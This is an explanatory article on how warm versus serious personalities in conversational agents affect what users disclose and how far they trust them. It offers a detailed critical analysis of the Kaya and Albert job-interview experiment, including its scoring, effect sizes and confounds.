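# Warm and Serious Conversational Agents: How Personality Affects What Users Disclose and How Far They Trust

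## What do warmth, seriousness, disclosure and trust mean for a conversational agent?

A conversational agent is software that talks with a person in text or speech. Text-based agents are usually called chatbots. Companies and researchers use conversational agents to interview job applicants, ask patients about their health, answer customers and keep lonely people company. All wording has a tone, so anyone who builds an agent has to give it some manner of speaking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, describes a friendly, positive personality as common. The main alternative is a calmer, more serious manner.

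The choice between a warm and a serious manner may affect what users reveal as well as how comfortable they feel. An interviewer wants to hear about weaknesses, a health agent needs information about missed medication, and users may tell a companion agent things they tell nobody else. If manner changes what people reveal, whoever sets it has some say over how much an employer, a clinic or a software company learns. In one field experiment, 316 job applicants confided slightly more in a serious agent than in a warm one. Interpreting that result depends on what warmth, seriousness, disclosure and trust mean.

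### Warmth and competence

The most widely used account of how people judge each other is the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues set out in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002). Its two main dimensions are warmth and competence. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) explains them as answers to two questions that any social animal faces on meeting another: whether the other is a friend or a foe, and whether it can act on its intentions.

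A person can seem warm but not competent, or the reverse. People admire those who seem both warm and competent, pity those who seem warm but incompetent, envy those who seem competent but cold, and feel contempt for those who seem neither. Making an agent friendlier therefore does not determine whether users will think it is competent.

People judge AI agents on the same two dimensions, according to research reviewed in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024) point out in *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages* that an agent's "personality" is an impression people read into its appearance and behaviour. Researchers measure this impression by having users rate statements. The warmth scale in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) has four statements: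 the chatbot is kind, friendly, warm and sociable. The scale in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* also includes "well-intentioned" and "sincere".

Cheerful wording may be enough to earn an agent a high score for friendliness, but it may not convince people that the agent has good intentions. People judge warmth partly by whether the other party's interests match their own. A job applicant may still doubt the intentions of an employer's interviewing agent, however pleasantly it chats, because the applicant knows the employer will read the transcript.

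### Why serious is not the opposite of warm

The opposite of warm is cold, which means unfriendly, indifferent or ill-meaning. A serious style is reserved, assertive and businesslike, with little small talk or expressed emotion. It need not be cold, and many well-liked doctors have it.

Research on how people describe themselves supports the distinction. In *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016) collected self-ratings from 1,808 people in Germany, France, Australia, Poland, China and the United States. Assertiveness (being self-confident, having leadership abilities) grouped with competence, while warmth grouped with morality (traits such as honesty and fairness). So an assertive agent is high on the first dimension but may be high or low on the second. Extraversion, which designers often use to make an agent "warm", was related to both dimensions,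 because extraverts are forceful as well as friendly.

Seriousness combines four traits. Calm means a low level of excitement, and formal describes vocabulary and grammar. A reserved speaker holds back feelings and private matters, and an assertive one states things firmly. These traits can occur separately. A football coach at half-time, for example, can be assertive without being calm.

Products already mix these traits. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's "Friendly" personality as warm and chatty, but also as having "calm clarity". Its "Candid" personality is serious in that it is direct and light on small talk, but it is also encouraging. Only "Professional" is described as formal. An agent's appearance can also combine warmth and seriousness. In *Calm beats cute*, Buchem, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues (2026) showed 126 people four designs for a small robot that leads breathing exercises. Participants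 rated a serene, meditative figure about as warm as a playful cartoon one, and more competent. They saw only pictures and didn't talk to the robot, but the finding is evidence against the idea that calm seems cold.

The cleanest way to study such traits is to vary each one independently. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Bots of Persuasion* with eight agents that asked for charitable donations. Each agent was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational in its arguments, and the eight agents covered every combination. The 360 participants were spread across the agents, so the researchers could separate the effect of pessimism from that of authority. Few studies isolate traits this clearly. Heppner and colleagues found that earlier researchers had created a "social" style with informal language in one study, small talk in another, and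 emoticons, sympathy or a search for common ground elsewhere, so two experiments on "warm" chatbots may have tested different things.

Language models also link styles to one another, so a designer who asks for friendliness will probably change other traits too. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, asked eight models to adopt one style at a time and checked what else changed. In everyday conversation, a request to be friendly made six of the eight less professional. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the friendly reply was judged more professional than a neutral one in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons, where 50% would have meant no difference. Attempts to restore the professionalism commonly weakened the friendliness. The judge in these comparisons was another language model, so human readers might judge the replies differently.

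### How designers give an agent its manner

In older systems, people wrote every line in advance, and the personality lay in the script, often with a matching picture, name or voice. Heppner and colleagues sorted verbal cues by difficulty. The easiest is an exclamation such as "Great!" or "Oh no!", followed by naming an emotion ("That's sad"), reassuring the user and looking for agreement. A separate set of cues shows attention, such as repeating or paraphrasing the user's last message. In their experiment, 168 people read short exchanges in the style of social media. A handful of the social cues made a chatbot seem warmer and more human but did not change how competent or trustworthy it seemed.

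A present-day agent runs on a large language model, which composes its own sentences, so the designer now guides the wording instead of writing it. The most common tool is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page publishes the ones for the company's Claude apps, which supply facts such as the date and encourage certain behaviours. A research agent may need only a single line. Cho and colleagues gave their models a topic and added "Please be friendly in your response", or the same sentence with another adjective. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) used more detailed instructions in *Personalized to Persuade*, requiring their warm assistant to open with one of three fixed greetings that praised the question and to place emojis from a prepared list at set points.

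Developers can also train a model further to give it a particular manner, a practice known as character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They trained three freely available models on 11 personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one, and report that this shaped the persona more effectively than a system prompt.

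Users can now also adjust an agent's personality themselves. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported that OpenAI added settings for individual traits in December 2025. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* page lists warmth and enthusiasm as separate controls, each with the options More, Default and Less. In its example, a user requests job-interview tips. With more warmth, the answer begins "You've got this. A little prep goes a long way", and with less, it begins "Preparation should include company research". The page describes reduced enthusiasm as "calmer and more objective". A user can therefore choose more warmth and less enthusiasm, a combination that a simple contrast between warm and serious does not cover.

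### What counts as self-disclosure

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information, thoughts or feelings. Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, describes it by its breadth, the range of topics, and its depth, how intimate the disclosure is. Someone who chats about commuting, cooking and football covers several topics without saying anything private.

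*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) divides depth into four levels. The answers below are invented replies to the question "How is your job going?"

| Depth | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Public information | "I run the night shift in a parcel warehouse." |
| Preferences and everyday facts about oneself | "I like nights better than days, because nobody rings me." |
| Personal meaning | "My father did this work, and I still want him to think I'm good at it." |
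| Emotional vulnerability | "I've hidden two stock errors this year. I lie awake waiting for someone to find them, and I'm ashamed." |

Kwok and colleagues placed utterances on this scale by using a language model to identify the information, thoughts and feelings in each one and grade them as shallow or deep. An utterance with one deep element is on the third level, and an utterance with two or more is on the fourth. The example of the hidden stock errors is on the fourth level because it reveals both a damaging fact and a painful feeling.

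Researchers measure disclosure in several ways, which do not always capture the same thing. The easiest is self-report. Cox (2024), in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, asked 187 people how likely they would be to give a life-insurance chatbot their income level, credit score or medical history. Such ratings measure intention, and people are poor at predicting what they will do when asked. In a second experiment, Cox had 156 people discuss their dental flossing with a chatbot and then labelled how specific their messages were. This measured actual behaviour, though on a subject with little at stake.

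Word counts are objective and easy to automate, but a long reply can be padding, and a chatty agent may elicit small talk. Coding for depth gets closer to what most people mean by opening up, but it depends on the judgment of the coder, human or machine, and a coder may miss how hard it was for a user to write a plain sentence. Counting items of personal data, such as a birth date or a salary, suits research on privacy. However, it leaves out feelings and opinions, and it treats a salary as equally private for everybody.

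Measuring whether people actually choose to share something with a real audience has the advantage that they stand to lose something. The job-interview experiment did this by having applicants decide whether to pass on a weakness and two controversial opinions to the hiring manager. However, a yes-or-no choice shows little about how much a person held back. None of these measures alone can distinguish true confessions from invented ones.

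### Trust and reliance

In this field, trust is a user's belief that an agent is competent, has integrity, and is benevolent. For a health agent, competence means knowing which medicines are dangerous together, integrity means being honest about, say, who can read the conversation, and benevolence means giving advice that serves the patient rather than an advertiser. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* divides trust into two broader parts, whether an AI does what its users need and whether it shows good intentions toward them.

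The three parts overlap with the dimensions of social judgment. Benevolence is close to warmth, and integrity is close to the morality that Abele and colleagues found alongside it. A study of whether warmth raises trust can therefore measure the same impression twice, once with each questionnaire. The standard warmth scale contains the word "trustworthy", and *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* removed it for this reason. Trust scales can also focus on ability. The one in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* covers confidence in the chatbot, its reliability and whether the user can trust it, but has no item on honesty or care, so a high score may mean mostly that the chatbot seemed to work.

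Reliance is acting on what an agent says. Yazan and colleagues measured it by having participants vote on a flood-protection budget for an imaginary city, talk to an assistant that argued against the experts, and vote again. *The Decision to Verify* treats reliance as agreeing with a chatbot's answer rather than checking it. People generally rely on what they trust, but not always. Among Yazan and colleagues' 407 participants, those who rated their own knowledge of AI higher trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more. In Genç and colleagues' study, people trusted the pessimistic charity agents less but tended to give more after talking to them, even though trust ratings did help to predict donations overall. Telling an agent a secret is also an action, so a high trust score is weak evidence that a user will do it.

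### Effect sizes and confounds

Studies of personality often report how large a difference was with a number called *d*:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around their average. Suppose that people who met a serious agent average 4.4 on a seven-point scale of openness, people who met a warm agent average 4.2, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.0. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by 1.0 gives a *d* of 0.2, which by convention counts as small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the serious-agent group outscores a randomly chosen person from the warm-agent group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. In Buchem and colleagues' robot study, the warmth ratings of the serene and the playful figure differed by a negligible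 *d* of 0.12, while a machine-like design scored far lower, with a *d* above 1.3. A small *d* can still matter for an agent that talks to millions of people, although it is a poor guide to what any one of them will do.

A confound is a difference between two conditions, other than the one being tested, that could explain the result. Randomly assigning people to agents controls for differences between the people, but not for differences between the agents. If the warm agent also writes longer messages, its users may disclose more because of the length. Cho and colleagues therefore told every model roughly how many words to use, and Yazan and colleagues gave the warm and the neutral assistant the same arguments in the same layout. When users choose the settings themselves, differences between people become a confound again, since people who turn ChatGPT's warmth up probably differ from people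 who turn it down.

### Two rival predictions

Either a warm or a serious manner could plausibly lead people to disclose more. Warmth may help by building rapport. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier research in which people told more to those they liked, and came to like those they had told things to. *Mind the Style* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a friendly style also tends to make an agent feel more like a companion in the conversation. An agent that volunteers something about itself may also prompt the user to do the same. Seriousness may help by creating respect and distance. According to the same review, a direct style comes across as clear and efficient, while a friendly one can seem out of place when people have come to get something done. A businesslike listener may also seem less likely to gossip, to be hurt or to expect friendship in return. This could make an awkward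 admission easier, much as some people would sooner tell a doctor than a neighbour. The two predictions conflict most when the listener works for someone with power over the speaker. An applicant, for example, has reason both to want a friendly listener and to be suspicious of one.

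## Did job applicants confide more in a warm interviewer or a serious one?

Applicants confided slightly more in the serious interviewer, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment during a real recruitment and described it in *Confiding in and Listening to Virtual Agents*. Three of the four researchers worked for Juji, the company that built the interviewing software.

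The employer was a financial firm hiring for an entry-level position, according to *The Effects of Virtual Agents' Characteristics on User Impressions and Language Use* (Akbar, Grover and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis of the same interviews. The firm told all 800 applicants to expect an emailed invitation to a "virtual interview" and encouraged them to use the interview to show what was distinctive about them. Half of the invitations led to Kaya, a warm and cheerful agent, and half to Albert, a reserved and assertive one. Over about three weeks, 157 people finished an interview with Kaya and 159 with Albert. Another 59 started but gave up, and the remaining 425 never started.

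About four in five of the applicants who finished were men, and nine in ten were between 18 and 35. On average they spent well over an hour on the interview and wrote about 1,600 words. They wanted the job, so admitting a weakness could hurt their chances, a risk laboratory volunteers seldom face.

### Kaya and Albert

Li and colleagues modelled their agents on two kinds of successful human interviewer. According to earlier research, warm and cheerful interviewers are good at building rapport, while serious and assertive ones are good at getting people to cooperate. The researchers wanted Kaya to come across as a friend and Albert as a counsellor.

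| | Kaya | Albert |
|---|---|---|
| Intended personality | Gregarious, cheerful, warm, agreeable, humorous | Reserved, calm, assertive, rational, careful |
| Sample lines | "I love romantic movies as they make me cry." | "It makes sense." "Understood." |
| Sentence types | Questions and suggestions, with emoticons and exclamations | Assertions and demands, often very short |
| Small talk | Plenty | Hardly any |
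| Encouragement | Empathy, comfort, agreement | Reassurance, commitment, forgiveness |

Kaya often volunteered something personal before asking for the same in return. The question about role models, for example, began "Everyone has a role model including me:) Mine is Margaret Hamilton" (the engineer who led work on the Apollo flight software). Kaya used what linguists call positive politeness, expressing liking and looking for common ground, while Albert used negative politeness, showing respect by keeping some distance and not imposing. Still pictures showed Kaya as a cheerful woman and Albert as a serious-looking man, so the agents differed in more than their wording.

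Both agents spoke scripted lines, which the designers grouped into topics. Each topic paired a response with a trigger, such as the start of the interview or a question about when the firm would decide. The software recognised triggers by matching an applicant's words against stored patterns. It asked follow-up questions first, then covered the compulsory topics in order, and filled gaps with small talk. This order meant it would reach every compulsory question however much an applicant strayed off topic.

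The software sometimes failed, and its excuses were written to fit each interviewer's personality. After one failure, Kaya wrote "I just had a brain freeze", and the applicant advised drinking warm water. Another applicant told Albert that the question was dumb. Li and colleagues take these replies as signs that people were being themselves, but two anecdotes are weak evidence for that.

Employers have since tried AI interviewers on a much larger scale. *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* (Shein, 2025) gives in its title the main result of an extensive study from the University of Chicago and Erasmus University Rotterdam. That study looks at the effects of using an AI interviewer at all, whereas the study with Kaya and Albert lets us compare two manners of interviewing.

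### What the agents asked

The interview had five parts. The agent began with five questions meant to build rapport, asking applicants to introduce themselves and then chatting about topics such as their hobbies, favourite film and role model. Applicants then completed a questionnaire of 20 statements designed to detect people who describe themselves too favourably.

In the third part, the agent asked for two opinions on controversial subjects. One question was "What important truth do very few people agree with you on?" It then asked for reasons or offered a counterargument. After that, it asked how confident the applicant was in the opinion and whether to share it with the hiring manager.

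The fourth part contained ten questions about the applicant's job preferences, skills, strengths and weaknesses. The agent also presented an analysis of the applicant's personality, including a top strength and a top weakness, and suggested how to use it. In the last part, applicants gave basic facts about themselves and rated the agent.

The analysis came from the words the applicant had typed so far. The software looked for cues such as particular words, phrases, emoticons and punctuation marks, and related each one to a trait with a simple equation:

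use of a cue = usual rate of the cue + (strength of its link to the trait × the person's level of the trait) + random error

If adventurous people use a certain phrase far more than others do, finding that phrase raises the estimate of adventurousness a good deal. The software estimated 35 traits in this way, five broad and 30 narrow. In the researchers' own tests, it needed about 1,000 words to measure 19 of them with good reliability. An applicant who had written only a few hundred words by the fourth part might therefore have received rather unreliable trait estimates.

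The hiring manager could see the candidates ranked by traits such as agreeableness. He picked 12 strong candidates from the 316 completed interviews and said he would have missed a few of them if he had judged by résumés alone.

### What the researchers expected

Li and colleagues predicted that applicants would confide more in Kaya because of her rapport with them, and listen more to Albert because of the respect he earned. They also predicted that applicants' own personalities would affect how they behaved with either agent.

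The prediction about Kaya came from earlier work on software that builds rapport by asking introductory questions and disclosing things about itself. But the research behind the two designs also gave reasons to expect the opposite. According to one source the researchers cite, small talk can block honest conversation. They also describe negative politeness as keeping an emotional distance so that the interviewer imposes less.

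### How they scored willingness to confide

The researchers calculated the confiding score from the applicants' three decisions about what to send to the hiring manager. Applicants made these decisions after they had told the agent their answers, so the score counts only what they allowed to be passed on. An applicant who typed a painful admission but refused to forward it would get no points for it.

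The agent asked applicants to name their biggest weakness, then told them which weakness its own analysis had found. Applicants scored 3 if they disagreed with the analysis, 2 if they were unsure, and 1 if they agreed. They then chose what the manager would see. They scored 0 for sending nothing, 1 for sending the weakness they had named, and 2 for sending the one the agent had suggested.

The two opinions were scored similarly. Low confidence in the opinion counted as 3, medium as 2 and high as 1. Sharing it counted as 1 and withholding it as 0.

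The researchers' description implies that each rating multiplies the matching decision, and that the score is the sum of the three products:

willingness to confide = (weakness rating × decision) + (confidence in opinion 1 × decision) + (confidence in opinion 2 × decision)

Li and colleagues consider people most willing to confide when they send the agent's suggestion despite disagreeing with it, or share an opinion they have no confidence in. Multiplication gives the most points in exactly those cases. Addition would be absurd because a person who hid a shaky opinion would get 3 + 0 = 3 points, more than the 1 + 1 = 2 for a person who shared a firm one. If multiplication is right, the score runs from 0 to 12.

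Marta, an invented applicant, names impatience as her biggest weakness. The agent suggests that she is disorganised. She rejects this but allows the manager to see "impatience". She is moderately sure of her first opinion, that most office meetings exist to reassure managers, so she shares it. She has only just thought of her second opinion, so she keeps it back.

| Item | Rating | Decision | Points |
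|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Disagrees with the agent: 3 | Sends her own: 1 | 3 |
| First opinion | Medium confidence: 2 | Shares it: 1 | 2 |
| Second opinion | Low confidence: 3 | Keeps it back: 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5 |

If Marta had sent the manager "disorganised" instead, while thinking it was false, the weakness would have scored 6 points and her total would have been 8. If she had sent it thinking it was accurate, the weakness would have scored only 2. So applicants get three times as many points for passing on a criticism they think is false as for one they think is accurate. The researchers reason that applicants want to look their best, so anyone who takes a needless risk must feel safe with the agent. But applicants who pass on a criticism they think is false at an agent's suggestion could also just be complying, which most people would not call confiding.

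### How they scored listening and impression management

The score for willingness to listen combined seven actions. Twice during the interview, the agent recommended an online article related to the topic, and the researchers recorded whether the applicant clicked the link.

The other five actions tested persuasion. The agent asked for the applicant's view on a subject, such as their greatest strength, and offered its own suggestion, which often differed. It asked the applicant to rate the suggestion, then tried to persuade them to send it to the manager in place of their original answer. The score depended on how strongly the applicant had disagreed with the suggestion and on what they finally chose.

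Li and colleagues compare this procedure with the Desert Survival Problem, in which people rank objects by their usefulness after a crash in the desert and a partner then argues for a different order. The weakness item in the confiding score followed almost the same steps, so an applicant who tended to go along with the agent could score well on both measures without being especially open.

The questionnaire in the second part measured impression management, or deliberately presenting oneself as better than one is. It came from the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a widely used test by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus. The impression management scale has 20 statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. *Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (2025) gives "I never take things that do not belong to me" as an example of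 a desirable but implausible statement. Ten of the statements instead admit to undesirable behavior, such as "I sometimes tell lies if I have to", and researchers reverse those answers before scoring.

Paulhus proposed that researchers either use the full range of the answers or give one point for each extremely virtuous answer, for a total between 0 and 20. The averages in the job-interview experiment were close to 13, which fits the second method. A higher score means more impression management, and Li and colleagues treated it as a sign that an applicant was less willing to confide.

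A high score doesn't prove that someone lied, because people who really do return extra change and never gossip would get the same score as people who only claim to.

### What the applicants did

The applicants noticed the personalities that the designers had intended. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated Kaya highest for being calm (3.89), cheerful (3.88) and warm (3.82), and Albert highest for being calm (4.15), rational (3.96) and assertive (3.58). Only Kaya's high rating for calmness was unexpected, because the designers had meant that trait for Albert. Kaya also seemed more like a friend than Albert did.

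| Measure | Kaya's average | Albert's average | Approximate *d* | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to confide | – | – | 0.27, higher with Albert | Yes |
| Willingness to listen | – | – | 0.23, higher with Albert | Yes |
| Trust | 3.65 | 3.84 | 0.21, higher with Albert | Just short |
| Likability | 3.54 | 3.32 | 0.20, higher with Kaya | No |
| Impression management | 12.93 | 12.68 | 0.07, lower with Albert | No |

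Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large in fewer than 5 out of 100 experiments.

Li and colleagues analysed how much applicants confided using a general linear model, which estimates the influence of several factors at once: the agent, the applicant's trust in it, how similar its personality seemed to the applicant's own, and the applicant's gender. With the other factors held constant, the agent made a difference (F(1, 302) = 5.38, coefficient 0.46). Chance alone would produce a result this strong about twice in 100 experiments. The applicant's gender made no significant difference.

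The coefficient means that applicants who met Albert scored about half a point higher on the 12-point scale than those who met Kaya. If the whole difference came from opinions of medium confidence, which are worth two points each, a little under one in four applicants would have shared an opinion after talking to Albert that they would have kept back after talking to Kaya.

The researchers give no average confiding score for either agent, but the size of the effect follows from the F value. The share of the variation that the agent accounts for, once the other factors have had their share, is

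F ÷ (F + 302) = 5.38 ÷ 307.38 = 0.0175

or 1.75%. The other 98% comes from differences between applicants and from noise in the measurements. The same figures give a *d* of about 2 × √(5.38 ÷ 302) = 0.27. At that size, an applicant who met Albert would outscore one who met Kaya about 57 times in 100.

With 316 people, that estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.05 to 0.49, so the real effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to close to medium-sized. Kaya is unlikely to have had an important advantage, although the researchers had predicted that Kaya would have the advantage.

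On the listening measure, applicants were more willing to follow Albert, as the researchers had expected (F(1, 302) = 4.15, coefficient 0.39). The choice of agent accounted for about 1.4% of the variation. Accepting the agent's suggestions also raises the confiding score, so the two results are not fully independent, and Albert's lead in confiding might be partly due to his lead in persuasion.

Li and colleagues found that, in one recruitment, applicants took slightly greater risks with the hiring manager after talking to Albert, the serious agent. They conclude that an agent like Albert "will make users willing to confide in and listen to the interviewer", which is too strong a claim for such a small effect. Many applicants also confided in Kaya, and one found the conversation "almost like writing in a journal". The experiment doesn't show whether people told Albert anything more intimate.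 *Trusting Virtual Agents* (Zhou, Mark and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with 1,280 users, again ties the serious agent's advantage to high-stakes job interviews.

### Liking, trust and honesty

Applicants liked Kaya a little more but trusted Albert a little more, based on combined ratings of the agent's competence, integrity and benevolence. Both differences were small (*d* = 0.2 each) and neither was significant, though the difference in trust came close (t(314) = 1.88; the threshold was about 1.97). If both differences are real, how much applicants liked an interviewer was a poor guide to how far they trusted it or what they let it pass on.

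Greater trust in Albert does not seem to fully explain why applicants confided more in him. When the model held trust constant, in effect comparing applicants who had given their agents the same trust ratings, those interviewed by Albert still confided more.

Research on friendship offers one possible reason. *To whom do we confide our secrets?*, by Slepian and Kirby, used self-reports and peer reports across five studies to examine whom people confide in. Compassionate and assertive people heard more secrets, while enthusiastic and polite people heard fewer. Slepian and Kirby describe assertiveness as having the drive to help, and politeness as a concern with social norms. People may therefore be less willing to tell a polite listener about something that breaks those norms.

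By this account, Albert's assertiveness helped him, while Kaya's enthusiasm may have offset some of the benefit of her empathy. An unpopular opinion is a small breach of social norms, but the comparison is loose because Slepian and Kirby studied secrets between people who knew each other, and people don't expect a friend to pass their secrets to an employer.

The data do not support Li and colleagues' further claim that applicants were more honest with Albert, which they base on the lower impression management score. The scores differed by a quarter of a point, while the typical spread among applicants was about three and a half points. If the agents had no effect on honesty, a gap at least that large would still appear in about half of such experiments. In the researchers' own model, the choice of agent did not significantly predict the score.

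The order of the interview may partly explain why there was so little difference. Applicants filled in the questionnaire after only five questions of conversation, so the agent's manner had little time to affect them. They made the decisions about opinions and weaknesses later, when they knew the agent better.

Both averages were also strikingly high. If the researchers gave one point per extreme answer, the typical applicant claimed an extreme degree of virtue on nearly two-thirds of the statements, whichever agent was asking. Applicants have good reason to polish their answers when an employer will see the results, and they may do so more if they suspect that software is judging them. In a survey of more than 1,400 job applicants who had taken a game-based skills test, those who strongly suspected that an algorithm was involved reported adjusting their behaviour the most (PsyPost, 2026).

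The form of the questions may matter too. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (2025), a study of 159 candidates and other professionals, found less bias towards flattering answers in chatbot assessments than in traditional tests. Kaya and Albert used the same traditional questionnaire, which may be why both groups gave similar answers.

### Why did trusting applicants try harder to impress?

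Applicants who trusted their agent more also scored higher for impression management, which is surprising because one might expect people to manage their image less with an interviewer they trust. Trust was the only factor in the model that predicted this score, and each additional point of trust was associated with 0.59 points more impression management (F(1, 302) = 5.65). The link is weak, as trust accounts for about 1.8% of the variation.

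Li and colleagues explain this with the theory that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other. People want to impress those they trust, such as their parents, so they would also want to impress an agent they trust. The researchers suggest that an agent could remind eager applicants to be honest, on the grounds that they can achieve more as their true selves.

Trust could have caused the flattering answers, but the timing makes this explanation less plausible. Applicants completed the impression management questionnaire near the beginning and rated their trust at the end. Trust would have had to form within the first five questions and then last for about an hour.

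Other explanations fit the order of events at least as well. Applicants who give favourable answers about themselves may also give favourable answers about the employer's software, particularly if they suspect that the employer will read them. Their trust ratings would then be impression management too. Conscientious people could also produce the pattern, because they behave well and can truthfully agree with more of the virtuous statements, and Li and colleagues found that applicants whose writing suggested conscientiousness trusted both agents more. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could if it raised some applicants' trust before they filled in the questionnaire, for instance by explaining who would read their answers.

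The researchers also write that applicants confided more in an agent the more they trusted it, although they give no figure for this. If so, trust went with both more confiding and more self-promotion. The two can go together because sharing something risky can be a way to impress. An applicant who sends a hiring manager an unpopular opinion may hope to look like an independent thinker, and a financial firm that asks for such opinions has given him some reason to think this will work.

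## Was it personality that made the difference?

Albert's personality may have led applicants to confide more, but the experiment can't establish this because Kaya and Albert differed in many ways besides warmth. Li and colleagues also measured confiding indirectly and made a statistical adjustment that can distort results.

### What else differed

The designers changed at least seven other things along with warmth. Each could have raised Albert's score, though the explanations below are only possibilities.

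| Difference | How it could have favoured Albert |
|---|---|
| Gender | Applicants may take a man more seriously as a recruiter for a financial firm |
| Picture | A serious face may look more professional than a cheerful one |
| Small talk | Chat about films may make the interview feel less important |
| Questioning strategy | Appeals to reason, rather than feelings, may elicit opinions that applicants are happy to defend |
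| Politeness | An interviewer who keeps some distance may seem less likely to judge |
| Means of persuasion | Reassurance may ease fears about the hiring manager better than empathy does |
| Sentence form | People may obey a demand but decline a suggestion |

A company could copy Albert as a whole without knowing which of these mattered. But a designer deciding how serious to make an agent needs to know, because a serious female agent, or a cheerful male one that never chats, would be just as easy to build.

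Some of the differences between the agents are arguably part of personality, since showing empathy makes an agent warmer, but gender is not. Li and colleagues made Kaya female and Albert male because earlier psychological research had found women to be warmer and more sensitive on average, and men more reserved and dominant. This may have made both characters more convincing, but applicants could have been responding to Albert's gender rather than his reserved manner.

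The confiding score depends on how applicants answered a request, and the software could word that request differently for each interviewer. Suppose Kaya asked, "Would you like to share this with the hiring manager?" and Albert wrote, "Share this with the hiring manager." More people might agree to Albert's command even if they felt no safer with him.

Calmness is an unlikely explanation. Applicants rated Albert a quarter of a point calmer than Kaya, but they gave both agents a higher rating for calmness than for any other trait.

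The size of the other contrasts is uncertain because Li and colleagues list only the top three traits for each agent. Albert's third-highest rating was 3.58 out of 5 for assertiveness, so he can't have scored higher than that for warmth. Kaya scored 3.82 for warmth, which is at least 0.24 points more than Albert and perhaps much more. But warmth was Kaya's third-highest trait, so Kaya could have scored as high as 3.82 for assertiveness. We therefore can't tell whether applicants found Albert more assertive than Kaya.

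### One character for each personality

Even if the agents had been matched on gender and small talk, there would still have been only one warm character and one serious one. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), Wells and Windschitl argued that an experiment that uses one person to represent a whole category in effect has a sample size of one, however many participants it has. One of their examples involves an experimenter who, by coincidence, is called Albert. They suspect that researchers would hesitate to draw conclusions about men and women if they had to write that participants reacted more to bad news from "Albert" than from "Trixie".

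The problem is easy to overlook. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists and psychology students a description of a study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions. When the description called them "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", just 8% of the psychology faculty pointed out that the study used only one man and one woman, compared with 63% when it gave their names.

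An experiment on eyewitnesses shows how much differences between individuals can matter. Wells and two colleagues had 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults give testimony, and asked other people how credible each witness was. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Earlier studies had mostly compared one child with one adult, and their results contradicted each other.

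Conversational agents probably vary in the same way. Some cheerful agents are charming and others are irritating, so Kaya may have been a poor example of a warm interviewer, or Albert an unusually good example of a serious one. The result could even point in the wrong direction. Wells and Windschitl calculate that if two categories really differ but their ranges overlap by half, picking one example of each at random puts them in the wrong order about 11% of the time. Recruiting more participants only makes that wrong result more likely to be statistically significant.

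The follow-up, *Trusting Virtual Agents*, covers 1,280 users, including 606 job applicants, but they talked to the same two interviewers, Kaya and Albert. The larger sample provides more evidence about those two agents, but not much more about warm and serious agents in general.

Researchers may not need dozens of characters. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, suggests that five to ten examples are often more than enough if they are chosen carefully and the result for each one is reported. He reanalysed a study that used 20 pairs of scenarios to test when people think it acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing. On average, people found it more acceptable if the wrongdoing was intentional, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. A researcher using only one pair could not have seen this variation, or that the effect was largest in a pair about a man who had cut himself,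 where participants may have wanted to get help for him rather than punish him.

### What the confiding score counted

The score counts only what applicants let the hiring manager see, so greater openness with Kaya could have lowered Kaya's score. An applicant at ease with Kaya might type an unpopular opinion, then withhold it from the manager and earn no points, while one who is wary of Albert might give a safe opinion and share it. To rule this out, independent readers would have to rate how risky the opinions were.

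Another problem is that the formula gave applicants more points for sharing an opinion they were unsure of, and the agent sometimes argued against the opinion before asking how confident they were. If Albert argued more forcefully, his applicants may have become less sure of themselves. Someone whose confidence fell from high to low would earn three points instead of one for the same decision to share.

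The weakness item is the least convincing part, because applicants could score highly on it just by complying. Those who rejected the agent's analysis got 6 points if they sent it to the manager anyway and 3 if they sent their own answer. Albert's overall lead was 0.46 points, so all of it could have come from about 15% of his applicants (0.46 ÷ 3), or about 24 people, sending his analysis when they would have sent their own answer with Kaya. Albert's lead on the listening score makes this explanation more plausible.

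In the researchers' defence, applicants made real choices that could affect whether they got a job, which is better evidence than a rating of how open they felt. The two opinion items also didn't require anyone to adopt the agent's view. If Albert still led on those two items alone, and applicants were about equally confident with both agents, compliance would be a much weaker explanation.

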